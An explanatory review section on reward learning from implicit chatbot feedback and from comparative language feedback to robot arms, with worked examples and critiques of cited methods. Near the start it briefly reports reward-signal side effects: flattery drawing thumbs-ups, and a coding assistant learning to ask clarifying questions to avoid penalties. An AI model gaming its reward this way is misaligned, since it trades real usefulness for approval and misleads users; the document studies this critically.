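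Other positive signals have similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up, or whether a user would continue chatting, were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but rewarded the full answer that followed, so the model came to prefer long answers to useful questions. The developers instead used these models as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. Cursor's coding assistant had the opposite problem with clarifying questions, because it learned to ask them to avoid penalties.

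### What a missing reaction means

Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, although users must have liked many of them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for signals such as copying an answer. A copy suggests approval, but a missing copy could mean that the user disliked the answer or had no reason to copy it. The second possibility is more likely for some answers than for others, since people often copy a useful fact into a document but seldom copy a friendly chat.

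Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy requires both that the user likes the answer and that the user is in a position to act on it. This gives four groups:

| | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copy | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer | No copy | No copy |

One network estimates the probability $p$ that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the probability $q$ that the user would act. If there is no copy, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

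$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 in two conversations. In the first, the user wants a fact for a report, and $q$ is 0.8. A missing copy then lowers the probability that the user liked the answer to 23%. In the second, the user is just chatting, and $q$ is 0.05. The probability falls only to 59%, so the missing copy is almost no evidence of dislike. ImplicitRM trains the reward model on these probabilities instead of treating every missing copy as a dislike, then recalculates them with the updated networks and repeats. Search engines correct for position bias in a similar way, by estimating how likely people were to look at each result.

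Wang and colleagues proved that this training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the groups are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the data show only how often people copy, which depends on the product of $p$ and $q$. If people copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 30% of such answers and copy every one they like, or like all of them and copy 30%. Distinguishing these cases requires something besides the copy data, such as an assumption about how the two probabilities vary from one answer to the next.

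In experiments, ImplicitRM predicted preferences better than 15 alternatives. On a dataset of safety judgments, it explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated missing reactions as dislikes and 75% for the best alternative. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the figures were 31%, 12% and 28%, in the same order. Training a language model with the safety reward model also made its answers safer.

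However, the researchers created the implicit feedback by hiding labels in existing datasets, so these results don't show how well the method works with real users. Even in the sparsest condition, users reacted to 10% of the answers they liked, and hearts are far rarer than that in Meta's chatbot. ImplicitRM also assumes that every positive reaction reflects a good answer, so it wouldn't have prevented the unnecessary goodbyes, because people did give hearts to messages that said goodbye.

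### Mouse movements and gaze

People who neither reply nor react still show how they read an answer through their gaze and mouse movements. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both from 59 online workers, who asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had chosen. The website logged their mouse position and their gaze, tracked by webcam, about ten times per second. In 695 cases, the workers saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which they preferred.

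A reward model given only the text predicted these choices with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) reached 64% with features such as how long people spent on each answer and how far they read. It reached 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. For short answers, the random forest relied more on gaze.

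The 64% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they then tested the model on. With all features, accuracy was 61%. The text-only models also had very few examples to learn from. More fundamentally, the features measure attention, and people may spend longer on an answer because they find it hard to follow.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. On a ten-point scale, an automatic judge rated the answers 0.12 points higher after training on predictions from text alone, and 0.35 points higher after training on predictions that also used the mouse. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. A check with human raters also favoured the behavioural signals over text alone, but it covered only 30 prompts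 and one language model, and the raters often disagreed.

### Privacy and consent

People who type "shorter" know that the chatbot will receive the message, but they are less likely to realise that their mouse movements could serve as training data. The workers in Chang and colleagues' study agreed to be recorded, and the researchers stored no video and removed the workers' identities before releasing the data. But they warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the more immediate concern, since it needs no camera and was the more useful signal in the study.

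Replies can also contain private information. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak it, and ask others to use their method only for research. Meta analysed its users' conversations in de-identified form under the chatbot's terms of service, after an internal review judged the risk minimal. But removing a name from an account doesn't remove what the person wrote, and the hearts in Meta's data were concentrated in personal conversations, including those in which people sought companionship.

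## Changing a robot's motion by saying how it should differ

A chatbot can act on "shorter and less apologetic" because it has already learned from text what those words mean for an email, but a robot arm told to "move farther from the stove" has to connect the words with camera images and joint movements. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a network to make this connection in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, so that people could improve a motion by talking instead of taking hold of the arm. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. The robot first learns which differences between motions phrases describe. It can then use a person's phrases to find a better motion immediately or to learn a lasting reward model.

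### Learning what "farther" means

Each training example consists of two motions, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A. If B is faster, the phrase might be "move faster". The phrase doesn't imply that B is better, so the example is still valid even if every user wants the robot to slow down. The robot can therefore learn what the phrases mean once and learn each user's taste later.

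In their simulations, Yang and colleagues generated these examples automatically. One arm picked up a cube next to a bottle in the Robosuite simulator, and another pressed a button in the Meta-World simulator. Reinforcement learning with randomly varied goals produced 448 motions for the first arm and 324 for the second. The researchers measured a few features of each motion, such as its speed, its height and its distance from the bottle, and wrote phrases for an increase or a decrease in each feature. They then used GPT-3.5 to reword these phrases, bringing the total to 629 for one arm and 660 for the other.

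The network receives the motions and the phrases but never the measured features. The features still determine what the phrases are about, so a developer who generates data this way has to guess in advance what people will want to change.

Two motions usually differ in several ways at once, as the manager's draft and edited email did. If B is both faster and higher than A, the pair appears with phrases about speed and phrases about height. The network also needs pairs in which the faster motion is lower to learn the difference between the two meanings.

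### One space for motions and phrases

A neural network turns each moment of a motion (the camera image, the position of the arm and the command to the motors) into an embedding. In an earlier version of the method, which Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, the average over all 500 time steps is the embedding $\phi$ of the whole motion. It does the job of the feature map in the preference perceptron, except that nobody has to design it. T5, an existing language model, turns the phrase $l$ into an embedding $\psi_l$ of the same size. Training then minimises

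$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi_l\cdot(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big).$$

This loss has the same form as the one for fitting a reward to comparisons, with the phrase in place of a person's weights. It is low when the step from A to B points in the same direction as the phrase.

The network could also lower this loss by making every embedding longer. If the product $\psi_l\cdot(\phi_B-\phi_A)$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.47. Doubling all the embeddings quadruples the product to 2 and cuts the loss to 0.13, although no direction has improved. A second loss therefore penalises motion embeddings longer than 1 and phrase embeddings whose length differs from 1:

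$$L_{\text{norm}} = a\big(\max(\|\phi_A\|-1,\,0) + \max(\|\phi_B\|-1,\,0)\big) + b\,\big(\|\psi_l\|-1\big)^2.$$

(Both papers print the last term as $\|\psi_l-1\|^2$ but describe it in words as above.) Hirota and colleagues set $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0.1. All phrase embeddings have a length close to 1, so a phrase sets the direction of a step but has little effect on its size, and "slightly faster" can't produce a much shorter step than "much faster".

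Training has two stages. The first keeps T5's parameters fixed and trains only the motion network, and the second trains both together. Yang and colleagues tested the result on motions and phrases kept out of training, counting how often $\psi_l\cdot(\phi_B-\phi_A)$ was positive, as it should be. It was positive 84.9% of the time in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World. When T5's parameters stayed fixed throughout training, accuracy was only about 76% and 73%.

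A likely reason for the difference is that "move closer to the cube" and "move farther from the cube" share most of their words. *OVITA* (2025), which describes another system for adapting robot motions, reports that embedding models often give similar embeddings to such sentences despite their opposite meanings. Training T5 on pairs of motions can make their embeddings more distinct.

The test is lenient because a phrase passes if its embedding points anywhere within 90 degrees of the right direction. The embedding of "move faster" could pass on most pairs and still lie too close to that of "move higher". The robot needs finer distinctions than this to choose a motion.

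### From a phrase to a better motion

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the first for distance from the stove and the second for speed. (Real embeddings are longer, and their numbers have no such labels.) The robot shows a motion with embedding (−0.6, 0.3), which passes close to the stove at moderate speed. Its owner says "move farther from the stove", which has embedding (1, 0). Adding the two embeddings gives (0.4, 0.3), which represents a motion that stays farther from the stove at the same speed.

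The robot may not know any motion with exactly this embedding. Yang and colleagues have it search a fixed set of motions for the one that maximises

$$\frac{\psi_l\cdot(\phi' - \phi_0)}{\|\phi'\|\,\|\phi_0\|},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the embedding of the motion on show and $\phi'$ that of a candidate. The robot performs the winner, the person responds with another phrase, and the process repeats.

Both papers call this formula cosine similarity, but strictly speaking it isn't. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree, whatever their lengths, so it would divide by the lengths of the two vectors in the product, $\psi_l$ and $\phi'-\phi_0$. The printed formula divides by the lengths of the two motion embeddings instead. This can change which motion wins:

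| Candidate | Embedding | Printed formula | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farther away, same speed | (0.4, 0.3) | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| Much farther away, faster | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.09 | 0.98 |
| Somewhat farther away, slower | (0.1, −0.1) | 7.38 | 0.87 |

Cosine similarity ranks the first candidate highest, which changes only what the owner asked about. The printed formula ranks the third highest because its embedding is short, which has nothing to do with the stove. If all the motion embeddings had the same length, the denominator would not affect the choice, and the robot would pick the motion in the set farthest from the stove, regardless of which motion it had just shown.

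### Going round in circles

Yang and colleagues ran 15 rounds of this process in each simulator and repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. Their simulated user compared the motion shown with the best one and usually mentioned the feature whose change would increase the reward most. The motions improved consistently in both simulators, but on average they never became as good as the best ones.

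The researchers' explanation is that each round is independent of earlier ones, so the robot can get stuck in a loop between good but suboptimal motions. Hirota and colleagues call the improvements "memoryless". For example, suppose the robot knows three motions and the user cares equally about distance from the stove and speed, so the reward is the sum of the two numbers.

| Motion | Embedding | Reward |
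|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| Quick | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 |
| Balanced | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 |

The robot starts with the cautious motion, which is slower than the balanced one, so the user says "move faster". The printed formula gives the quick motion a score of 0.98 and the balanced one 0.65, so the robot shows the quick one. The user then says "move farther from the stove". By symmetry, the cautious motion now scores 0.98 and the balanced one 0.65, so the robot shows the cautious motion again. If the user keeps giving these corrections, the robot alternates between the quick and cautious motions and never shows the balanced one.

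True cosine similarity would pick the balanced motion in the first round, by 0.86 to 0.71. If the experiments used the formula as printed, it may have caused some of the looping. But correcting the formula wouldn't make the robot remember earlier remarks. In the second round, the user has objected that the cautious motion is too slow. A robot that remembered both remarks could work out that the user wants some of each quality.

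The simulated user may also have lowered the results. Yang and colleagues define it so that it can't accept a motion. Even when shown the best one, it picks a feature at random and asks for a change, and the robot switches to a worse one.

Tien and colleagues had run a similar experiment with 22 candidate motions, starting from the worst. Rewards rose faster when the simulated user always named the most important feature than when the choice was noisy. The researchers had thought that improving one feature might lower the reward by making others worse. They didn't see this, but suspected that was only because the set of motions was so small.

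### Ten people and a spoon

Yang and colleagues ran a user study with a real six-joint robot arm in front of a model kitchen. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. They split 321 recorded motions and 496 phrases between training and testing the embeddings, and recorded another 32 motions for the robot to choose from during the study. Ten people each started with a poor motion and offered at most ten phrases, stopping earlier if they were satisfied.

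In a survey afterwards, participants rated the experience and the speed of adaptation favourably. The distribution of rounds needed had two peaks, so the robot satisfied some people considerably sooner than others. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 32 motions may not have included what some participants wanted. Some people may also have been harder to please.

This study shows little more than that people can use the system. It didn't compare the system with another method, so the favourable ratings could partly reflect the novelty of talking to a robot. The instructions also told participants to have the robot pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, at whatever speed they preferred, and gave "avoid the pan better" as an example of what to say. The training phrases covered these same aspects. Someone at home might say "careful, that's hot", which isn't a comparison, or mention an object missing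 from the training data, such as a kettle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can handle feedback only about objects in its training data.

The restriction to a fixed set of motions is easier to overcome. Yang and colleagues point out that a robot could search for new motions with reinforcement learning or a planner, though this would take more computation. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) instead sets the parameters of a compact mathematical description of a movement. On 31 real tabletop tasks, this system succeeded 54% of the time without feedback, compared with 35% for the best alternative. With up to three rounds of feedback in ordinary language, its lead grew from 19 to 30 percentage points.

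### One sentence for a robot that no longer learns

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Retraining such a model takes new demonstrations and hours of computation. In *Training-Free Action Correction for VLA Model Failures via Language Feedback*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) examined which failures a person could correct with a sentence, without changing the model. They first sorted the failures of two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks outside the models' training data. The shares are out of 73 tasks for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5.

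| What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot misreads the instruction and handles the wrong object | 47% | 50% |
| It ignores the target object | 25% | 22% |
| It reaches the right object, but grasps too shallowly or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| It completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 6% |

Kwon and colleagues' system, CorrectVLA, addresses only the third type, in which the robot has the right plan but the size of its movements is off. A person watches a failed attempt and types a correction such as "shift it slightly to the right by 1–2 seconds". A language model extracts the direction, the strength and the time. It expresses the strength as a number, from 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1 for "much". If the number is 0.4, the amount the system adds to the robot's sideways command rises smoothly from zero at 1 second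 to 0.4 at 1.5 seconds, then falls smoothly back to zero at 2 seconds. The system makes the same addition in every later attempt at that task.

Unlike the phrase embeddings of Yang and colleagues, this distinguishes a small change from a large one and needs no training pairs. But it requires more from the person, who has to decide whether "farther from the stove" means left, right or up, because the system can't add that phrase to a command as a direction. The person also has to judge the timing closely. One successful correction was "down little", from 2.0 to 2.3 seconds.

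| Test of π0.5 | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 1,861 of 2,000 | 1,926 of 2,000 |
| Simulation, new tasks | 122 of 450 | 155 of 450 |
| Real arm in a new position | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In simulation, the corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks but only 33 of 328 on new ones, where most failures were of other types. Corrections that a vision-language model wrote after viewing the failures fixed none.

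Some of the rescued attempts might have succeeded on a second try anyway, because π0.5 chooses its actions partly at random. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this effect with the same model and a trained network that intervened when the robot stalled. On a task with a hammer, 63.5% of failed attempts succeeded with the network's help, but 43.2% succeeded when the researchers simply reran them. A fixed rule that moved the arm back to an earlier posture raised the success rate about as much as the network did. On three other tasks, the network made no detectable difference.

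Kwon and colleagues report no such repeat runs. Their totals also equal the original successes plus the rescued failures, so either the corrections spoiled no attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, or the totals leave such attempts out. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, though, because on one of the new tasks all five attempts failed without the correction and all five succeeded with it. The vision-language model's score of zero also suggests that second tries rarely succeeded by luck, unless its bad corrections spoiled tries that would have succeeded.

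The improvement on the real arm is much too large to be luck. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts until the researchers moved its base, which made it miss the objects it reached for. After one correction, it succeeded in all ten attempts with the original object and location, all five with the object in a new place, and four of five with a different object in a new place. Conditions were close to ideal for the method, because moving the base probably shifted every grasp in a similar way, which a constant correction can cancel. Faults in ordinary use are more varied. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* estimates that even idealised feedback, with a human expert stepping in, would raise success rates on real robots by 35%.

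## Learning a reward model from comparative phrases

A robot that responds only to the latest phrase can alternate between two flawed motions indefinitely. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues also use the phrases to train a reward model, which retains what the robot learned from earlier ones. In the kitchen example, the user asked for more speed after the cautious motion and for more distance from the stove after the quick one. A linear reward model that starts at zero and takes one training step per phrase ends up with a weight of 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on distance. It scores the balanced motion at 0.6 and the other two at 0.5 each, so the robot then shows the balanced motion.

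Each round of training needs only one motion and one phrase. Yang and colleagues showed people motions picked at random, and Hirota and colleagues later developed a way to pick more informative ones.

### Two kinds of preference from one phrase

Suppose the robot shows a motion with embedding $\phi$ and its owner says "move farther from the stove", which has embedding $\psi$. The sum $\phi+\psi$ represents a motion like the one shown, but farther from the stove. The robot doesn't have to find or perform this motion. It only assumes that the owner would prefer it, and fits the reward model $r$ to that preference using the Bradley-Terry model. Yang and colleagues call this the explicit loss:

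$$L_{\text{explicit}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(\phi+\psi)-r(\phi)\big).$$

The owner could also have asked for more speed or more height, but chose to mention the stove. Yang and colleagues infer that moving away from the stove would probably help more than any other change. They therefore sample $k$ other phrases from a stored collection and work out where each would have led. With $\tilde\psi_j$ for the embedding of the $j$-th unchosen phrase, the implicit loss is

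$$L_{\text{implicit}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\sigma\big(r(\phi+\psi)-r(\phi+\tilde\psi_j)\big).$$

Training minimises the explicit loss plus $\delta$ times the implicit loss, averaged over all the owner's remarks so far. Yang and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight ($\delta$ = 1), and Hirota and colleagues made $\delta$ adjustable. Each remark yields $k+1$ preferences, but all of them involve motions the owner has never seen.

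### Fast, but not too fast

If the reward is a weighted sum, $r(\phi)=w\cdot\phi$, the explicit loss becomes very simple. The difference between the two rewards is

$$w\cdot(\phi+\psi)-w\cdot\phi = w\cdot\psi,$$

so the predicted probability that the owner prefers the imagined motion is $\sigma(w\cdot\psi)$. The motion shown has dropped out. "Move farther from the stove" teaches the robot the same thing whether the arm passed 5 cm from the stove or 50 cm from it.

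A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot\psi)\big)\,\psi.$$

This is the preference perceptron's update with $\psi$ in place of the difference in features, except that the steps shrink as the model's predictions come to match the owner's feedback. The perceptron computes the difference from two actual versions, whereas here a network computes $\psi$ from a phrase. If the embedding of "farther" also points slightly towards "faster", every remark about the stove will raise the weight on speed.

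A linear reward can't represent a wish for a motion that is fast, but not too fast, because if more speed raises the reward at one speed, it does so at every speed. An owner with this wish will say "faster" after a slow motion and "slower" after a very fast one, and the two remarks will largely cancel out in a linear reward. Yang and colleagues use a neural network, which can represent a reward that rises with speed to a peak and then falls.

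The network may still fail to learn the peak, because phrase embeddings have a length of about 1 and motion embeddings are no longer than that. Suppose the owner's ideal speed is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The robot shows a motion at speed 0.2, the owner says "faster", and the imagined motion has a speed of 1.2. When the robot shows a motion at 0.9, the owner says "slower", and the imagined speed is −0.1. The explicit loss then trains the network to score 1.2 above 0.2, and −0.1 above 0.9. No reward with a single peak fits both preferences. If the peak is between 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, −0.1 must be worse than 0.2 and 1.2 worse than 0.9, which makes the preferences circular. Steps of 0.2 would avoid this conflict, since 0.4 is better than 0.2 and 0.7 is better than 0.9. Neither paper tested peaked preferences in simulation, because the simulated people all had linear rewards.

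### What the unchosen phrases add

With a linear reward, the implicit loss also doesn't depend on the motion shown, only on $w\cdot(\psi-\tilde\psi)$. Suppose the weights for speed and distance from the stove are $w$ = (0.2, 0.5). The owner says "farther", with embedding (0, 1). The robot samples one unchosen phrase, "faster", with embedding (1, 0), and takes a step of size 1 with both losses weighted equally.

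- For the explicit loss, $w\cdot\psi$ is 0.5 and $1-\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.378. This adds 0.378 to the weight on distance.
- For the implicit loss, $w\cdot(\psi-\tilde\psi)$ is 0.3 and $1-\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.426. This adds 0.426 to the weight on distance and subtracts 0.426 from the weight on speed.

The new weights are about (−0.23, 1.30). The robot now prefers slow motions, although the owner said nothing about speed.

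The result depends on which unchosen phrases the robot samples. If it samples both "faster" and "slower", their effects on speed nearly cancel out, and the new weights are about (0.15, 1.26). Further remarks about distance alone would then move the weight on speed towards zero, but not below it. In effect, the robot infers that speed matters little to the owner, which is much more reasonable than inferring that speed is bad because the owner didn't mention it. Yang and colleagues started from lists with as many wordings for each increase as for the matching decrease, but a small sample can still be unbalanced by chance.

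The owner can also correct the error by mentioning speed later. Suppose they say "farther" four times as often as "faster", and the robot always uses the other phrase as the unchosen one. The implicit loss is then lowest when the weight on distance exceeds the weight on speed by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The implicit loss determines only this difference, and the explicit loss pushes both weights up, so the weight on speed eventually becomes positive. This correction doesn't happen if the owner never mentions speed.

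### When silence is evidence

People who don't mention speed may not care about it, or they may already be satisfied with it. Someone who cares twice as much about speed as about distance from the stove will still mention the distance if the arm is already moving at the right speed. A linear model can't account for this because it ignores the motion shown. Showing varied motions helps because some will be too slow, which gives people a reason to mention speed.

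People may also not think to mention speed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheap packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

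In most of their simulations, such errors didn't change what the robot did. But when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and the person had overlooked the best one, the robot could learn the opposite of the truth. The implicit loss carries a similar risk, because it treats every sampled phrase as one that the owner could have said and decided against. Participants in the user studies saw examples of phrases about speed, the pan and the spoon, but someone at home may not know that the robot understands remarks about speed.

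When a person is deliberately teaching, what they leave out can be very informative. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had people who knew the value of each coloured shape in a game teach a learner which ones to collect, by sending it messages after each of ten rounds. One artificial learner used only what the teacher said. Another also lowered its estimates for every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned, and took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise. With live teachers, the first scored 34.7% of the maximum and the second 42.8%, compared with 44.3% for human learners, who could also see their scores. Because the second learner differed in two ways, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the teacher's omissions.

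A more cautious approach treats unmentioned features as irrelevant instead of bad. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people chose between two mushrooms and said which features had mattered. The method created more training pairs by swapping the values of the other features between the mushrooms and keeping the person's choice. For a linear reward, this has much the same effect as sampling both "faster" and "slower", because it moves the weights on unmentioned features towards zero. In a study with 36 people, the full method, which also asked for a preference on each feature, produced more accurate rewards than using comparisons alone. Its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. The method assumes only that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to that particular choice, so the person may still care about it in other choices.

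There is also a general argument for reading people literally. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared robots that assume people are trying to teach them with robots that assume people are pursuing their own goals. They proved that wrongly assuming people are teaching is never better than wrongly assuming they are pursuing their own goals. In data from 60 people, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. These people gave demonstrations, so the result doesn't settle how a robot should interpret phrases, but it is a reason not to read too much into what people leave out.

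A developer who is unsure how people choose their words can lower $\delta$. With $\delta$ = 0.25 and "faster" as the only unchosen phrase, the weights in the example become (0.09, 0.98), and the robot still prefers faster motions. The robot could also tell people what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants received an explanation naming the feature in question before only some of their comparisons. If a robot that learns from phrases gave such explanations, it would at least know that its owner had thought about that feature.

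### Phrases against comparisons in simulation

Yang and colleagues tested whether phrases teach a reward model faster than choices between two motions. They simulated three people in each of their environments, Robosuite and Meta-World, and gave each person random weights on features such as speed and height. When shown one motion, a simulated person chose a phrase by the same rule as in the earlier experiment. When shown two motions, the person chose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods used motions picked at random.

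The researchers measured how closely the learned model's predicted choices matched the simulated person's, and how good its top-ranked motion was. Phrases led to faster learning by both measures. In the later simulations of Hirota and colleagues, which included five people in Robosuite, the predictions of the model trained on comparisons kept improving on average, but the motion it ranked first got worse. A model can order most pairs correctly and still be wrong about the best motion, which is the one the robot will perform.

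One reason for the advantage is that a phrase can carry more information than a choice between two motions, which provides at most one bit. In Robosuite, a simulated person could ask for an increase or a decrease in any of five features, which makes ten possible requests and up to 3.3 bits. In Meta-World, with three features, the limit is 2.6 bits.

The simulated people also always knew the best motion, which real people may not. Their phrases described how to get closer to it, whereas their choices only compared the two motions shown. The network had also learned the meanings of phrases about the same features that determined the simulated people's rewards. Neither paper included comparisons that the robot had chosen to be informative, so the results show only that phrases are better than random comparisons.

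Yang and colleagues found that training with both losses worked better than training with either one alone, and Hirota and colleagues found the same. This supports using the implicit loss when its main assumption is true. The assumption was largely true here because the simulated people considered every feature and usually mentioned the most valuable change. The results don't show that real people's silence is equally informative, and none of the user studies tested the method without the implicit loss.

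### Ten people compare the two methods

The ten people who corrected the spoon-fetching robot in the first user study trained reward models for it in a second study. Each person answered 20 queries with phrases and 20 with comparisons, and half of the participants started with comparisons. After every five queries, the robot performed the motion that its current model ranked first, and the participant rated that motion from 1 to 5.

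In a survey afterwards, participants rated how quickly the robot adapted, how much they noticed it learning, and how its learning affected the interaction and their trust in it. The average score was 23.9% higher for phrases than for comparisons (for example, about 3.7 instead of 3.0 on a five-point scale). Ratings of the robot's motions over the whole session were also significantly higher with phrases.

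Participants took 11.3% less time per query with phrases, even though they had to type them. They watched one motion instead of two, so thinking and typing must have used up much of the time this saved. Response times also varied more with phrases, partly because some people wrote long sentences. Hirota and colleagues expect that speaking would be faster than typing.

Participants also said which aspects of each method they found satisfactory:

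| Aspect | Phrases | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

More people found comparisons convenient, probably because pressing a button is easier than saying what you want. Evidently, a method that saves time isn't always more convenient. A robot could combine the two methods by asking for a comparison when its owner has nothing to add.

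The ratings of the robot's motions fell between the fifth and tenth phrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five phrases may have been too high by chance, since it varied widely among only ten people. Participants may also have been more lenient early on, because they had watched just five motions, compared with ten in the comparison condition. The model may also have actually gotten worse for a while, since the implicit loss can push weights in the wrong direction after only a few phrases, as in the example with speed.

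Several features of the study favoured phrases. Participants had practised giving them in the first study, and Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the second. Participants also averaged about 24 years old and rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5, so they may have been unusually good at phrasing requests for a robot. The random comparisons probably included many pairs of similar motions, which are tedious to judge and give the robot little information.

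### Choosing which motion to show

A robot can learn more from the same number of phrases if it chooses carefully which motions to show. Hirota and colleagues adapted a method from *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which had robots choose comparisons whose answers they couldn't predict but which people could answer easily. For phrases, the robot shows the motion $\phi$ with the highest mutual information between the owner's weights $w$ and the phrase $l$ they will say:

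$$I(w;l\mid\phi)=H(l\mid\phi)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(l\mid\phi,w)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the owner's weights, because the owner may be undecided between several phrases. A motion scores highly if owners with different tastes would respond differently to it and each would have little doubt about which phrase to use.

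To compute this, the robot needs a model of how people respond. Hirota and colleagues assume that the reward is linear (apart from a possible constant) and that the weights and the motion embeddings all have a length of about 1. The motion with the highest reward is then the one whose embedding equals $w$, because the product of two vectors of length 1 is greatest when they are the same. The step from the motion shown to the best one is $w-\phi$, and the model makes a phrase more likely the more closely it points along this step:

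$$P(l\mid\phi,w)=\frac{\psi_l\cdot(w-\phi)}{\sum_{l'}\psi_{l'}\cdot(w-\phi)}.$$

Unlike in the explicit loss with a linear reward, the motion shown matters here because it affects what the owner will say, and so can affect how much the robot learns.

Suppose the robot's owner cares either only about speed, with weights (1, 0), or only about distance from the stove, with weights (0, 1), and the robot assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. The formula gives negative values for phrases that point the wrong way. Probabilities can't be negative, so the table uses zero for those phrases.

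| Motion shown | Owner who wants speed | Owner who wants distance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and close to the stove (−0.7, −0.7) | "Faster" 71%, "farther" 29% | "Faster" 29%, "farther" 71% | 0.13 bits |
| Fast and far from the stove (0.7, 0.7) | "Faster" 30%, "closer" 70% | "Slower" 70%, "farther" 30% | 1 bit |

The first motion is bad in both respects, so either owner might mention either fault, and the robot learns little. After the second motion, the robot could tell from any of the four phrases which owner it has.

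In the second row, the model also predicts a request to move the arm closer to the stove, which an owner who cares only about speed has no reason to want. It predicts this because it assumes that all motions have length 1, so the arm can gain speed only by giving up distance from the stove. Such an owner would probably just say "faster". The simulated people followed a different rule, which never favours a change in a feature they don't care about, so the simulations at least tested the method with people who didn't match its assumptions exactly.

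The robot can't consider every possible set of weights, so it samples plausible ones from an approximate distribution, along with phrases that people with those weights might say. It then averages the logarithm of the ratio between each phrase's probability under one set of weights and its average probability across all the sampled sets. The printed formula pairs every phrase with every set of weights and counts all the pairs equally. This is wrong unless the robot samples separate phrases for each set of weights, because it gives unlikely phrases too much influence. In the example, the slow motion would score −0.14 and a motion to which both owners would respond identically would score 0, so the robot would choose the second motion, even though it would learn nothing from it. Weighting each pair by the probability of the phrase gives the correct score for the slow motion, 0.13. The method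 beat random queries in simulation, so the code probably handled this correctly.

### Active queries in simulation

Hirota and colleagues compared their method, ActiveLanguage, with three other active methods. One of them chooses motions in the same way but learns a different reward model:

| Method | How it chooses the next motion | Reward model it learns |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveLanguage | Most information, according to sampled linear rewards | One neural network |
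| PurelyBayesian | Same as ActiveLanguage | Average of the sampled linear weights |
| BALD | Most information, according to several neural networks | Average of the networks |
| QueryByCommittee | Greatest disagreement among several networks about the motion's reward | Several neural networks |

ActiveLanguage learned faster than random queries in both environments. It also predicted the simulated people's preferences better than the other three active methods, but it was only slightly better at finding the best motion in Meta-World and no better in Robosuite. PurelyBayesian's results fluctuated because it drew a new sample of weights after every phrase. The methods with several networks have to train all of them, and Hirota and colleagues suspect that the networks were too similar for their disagreements to be informative.

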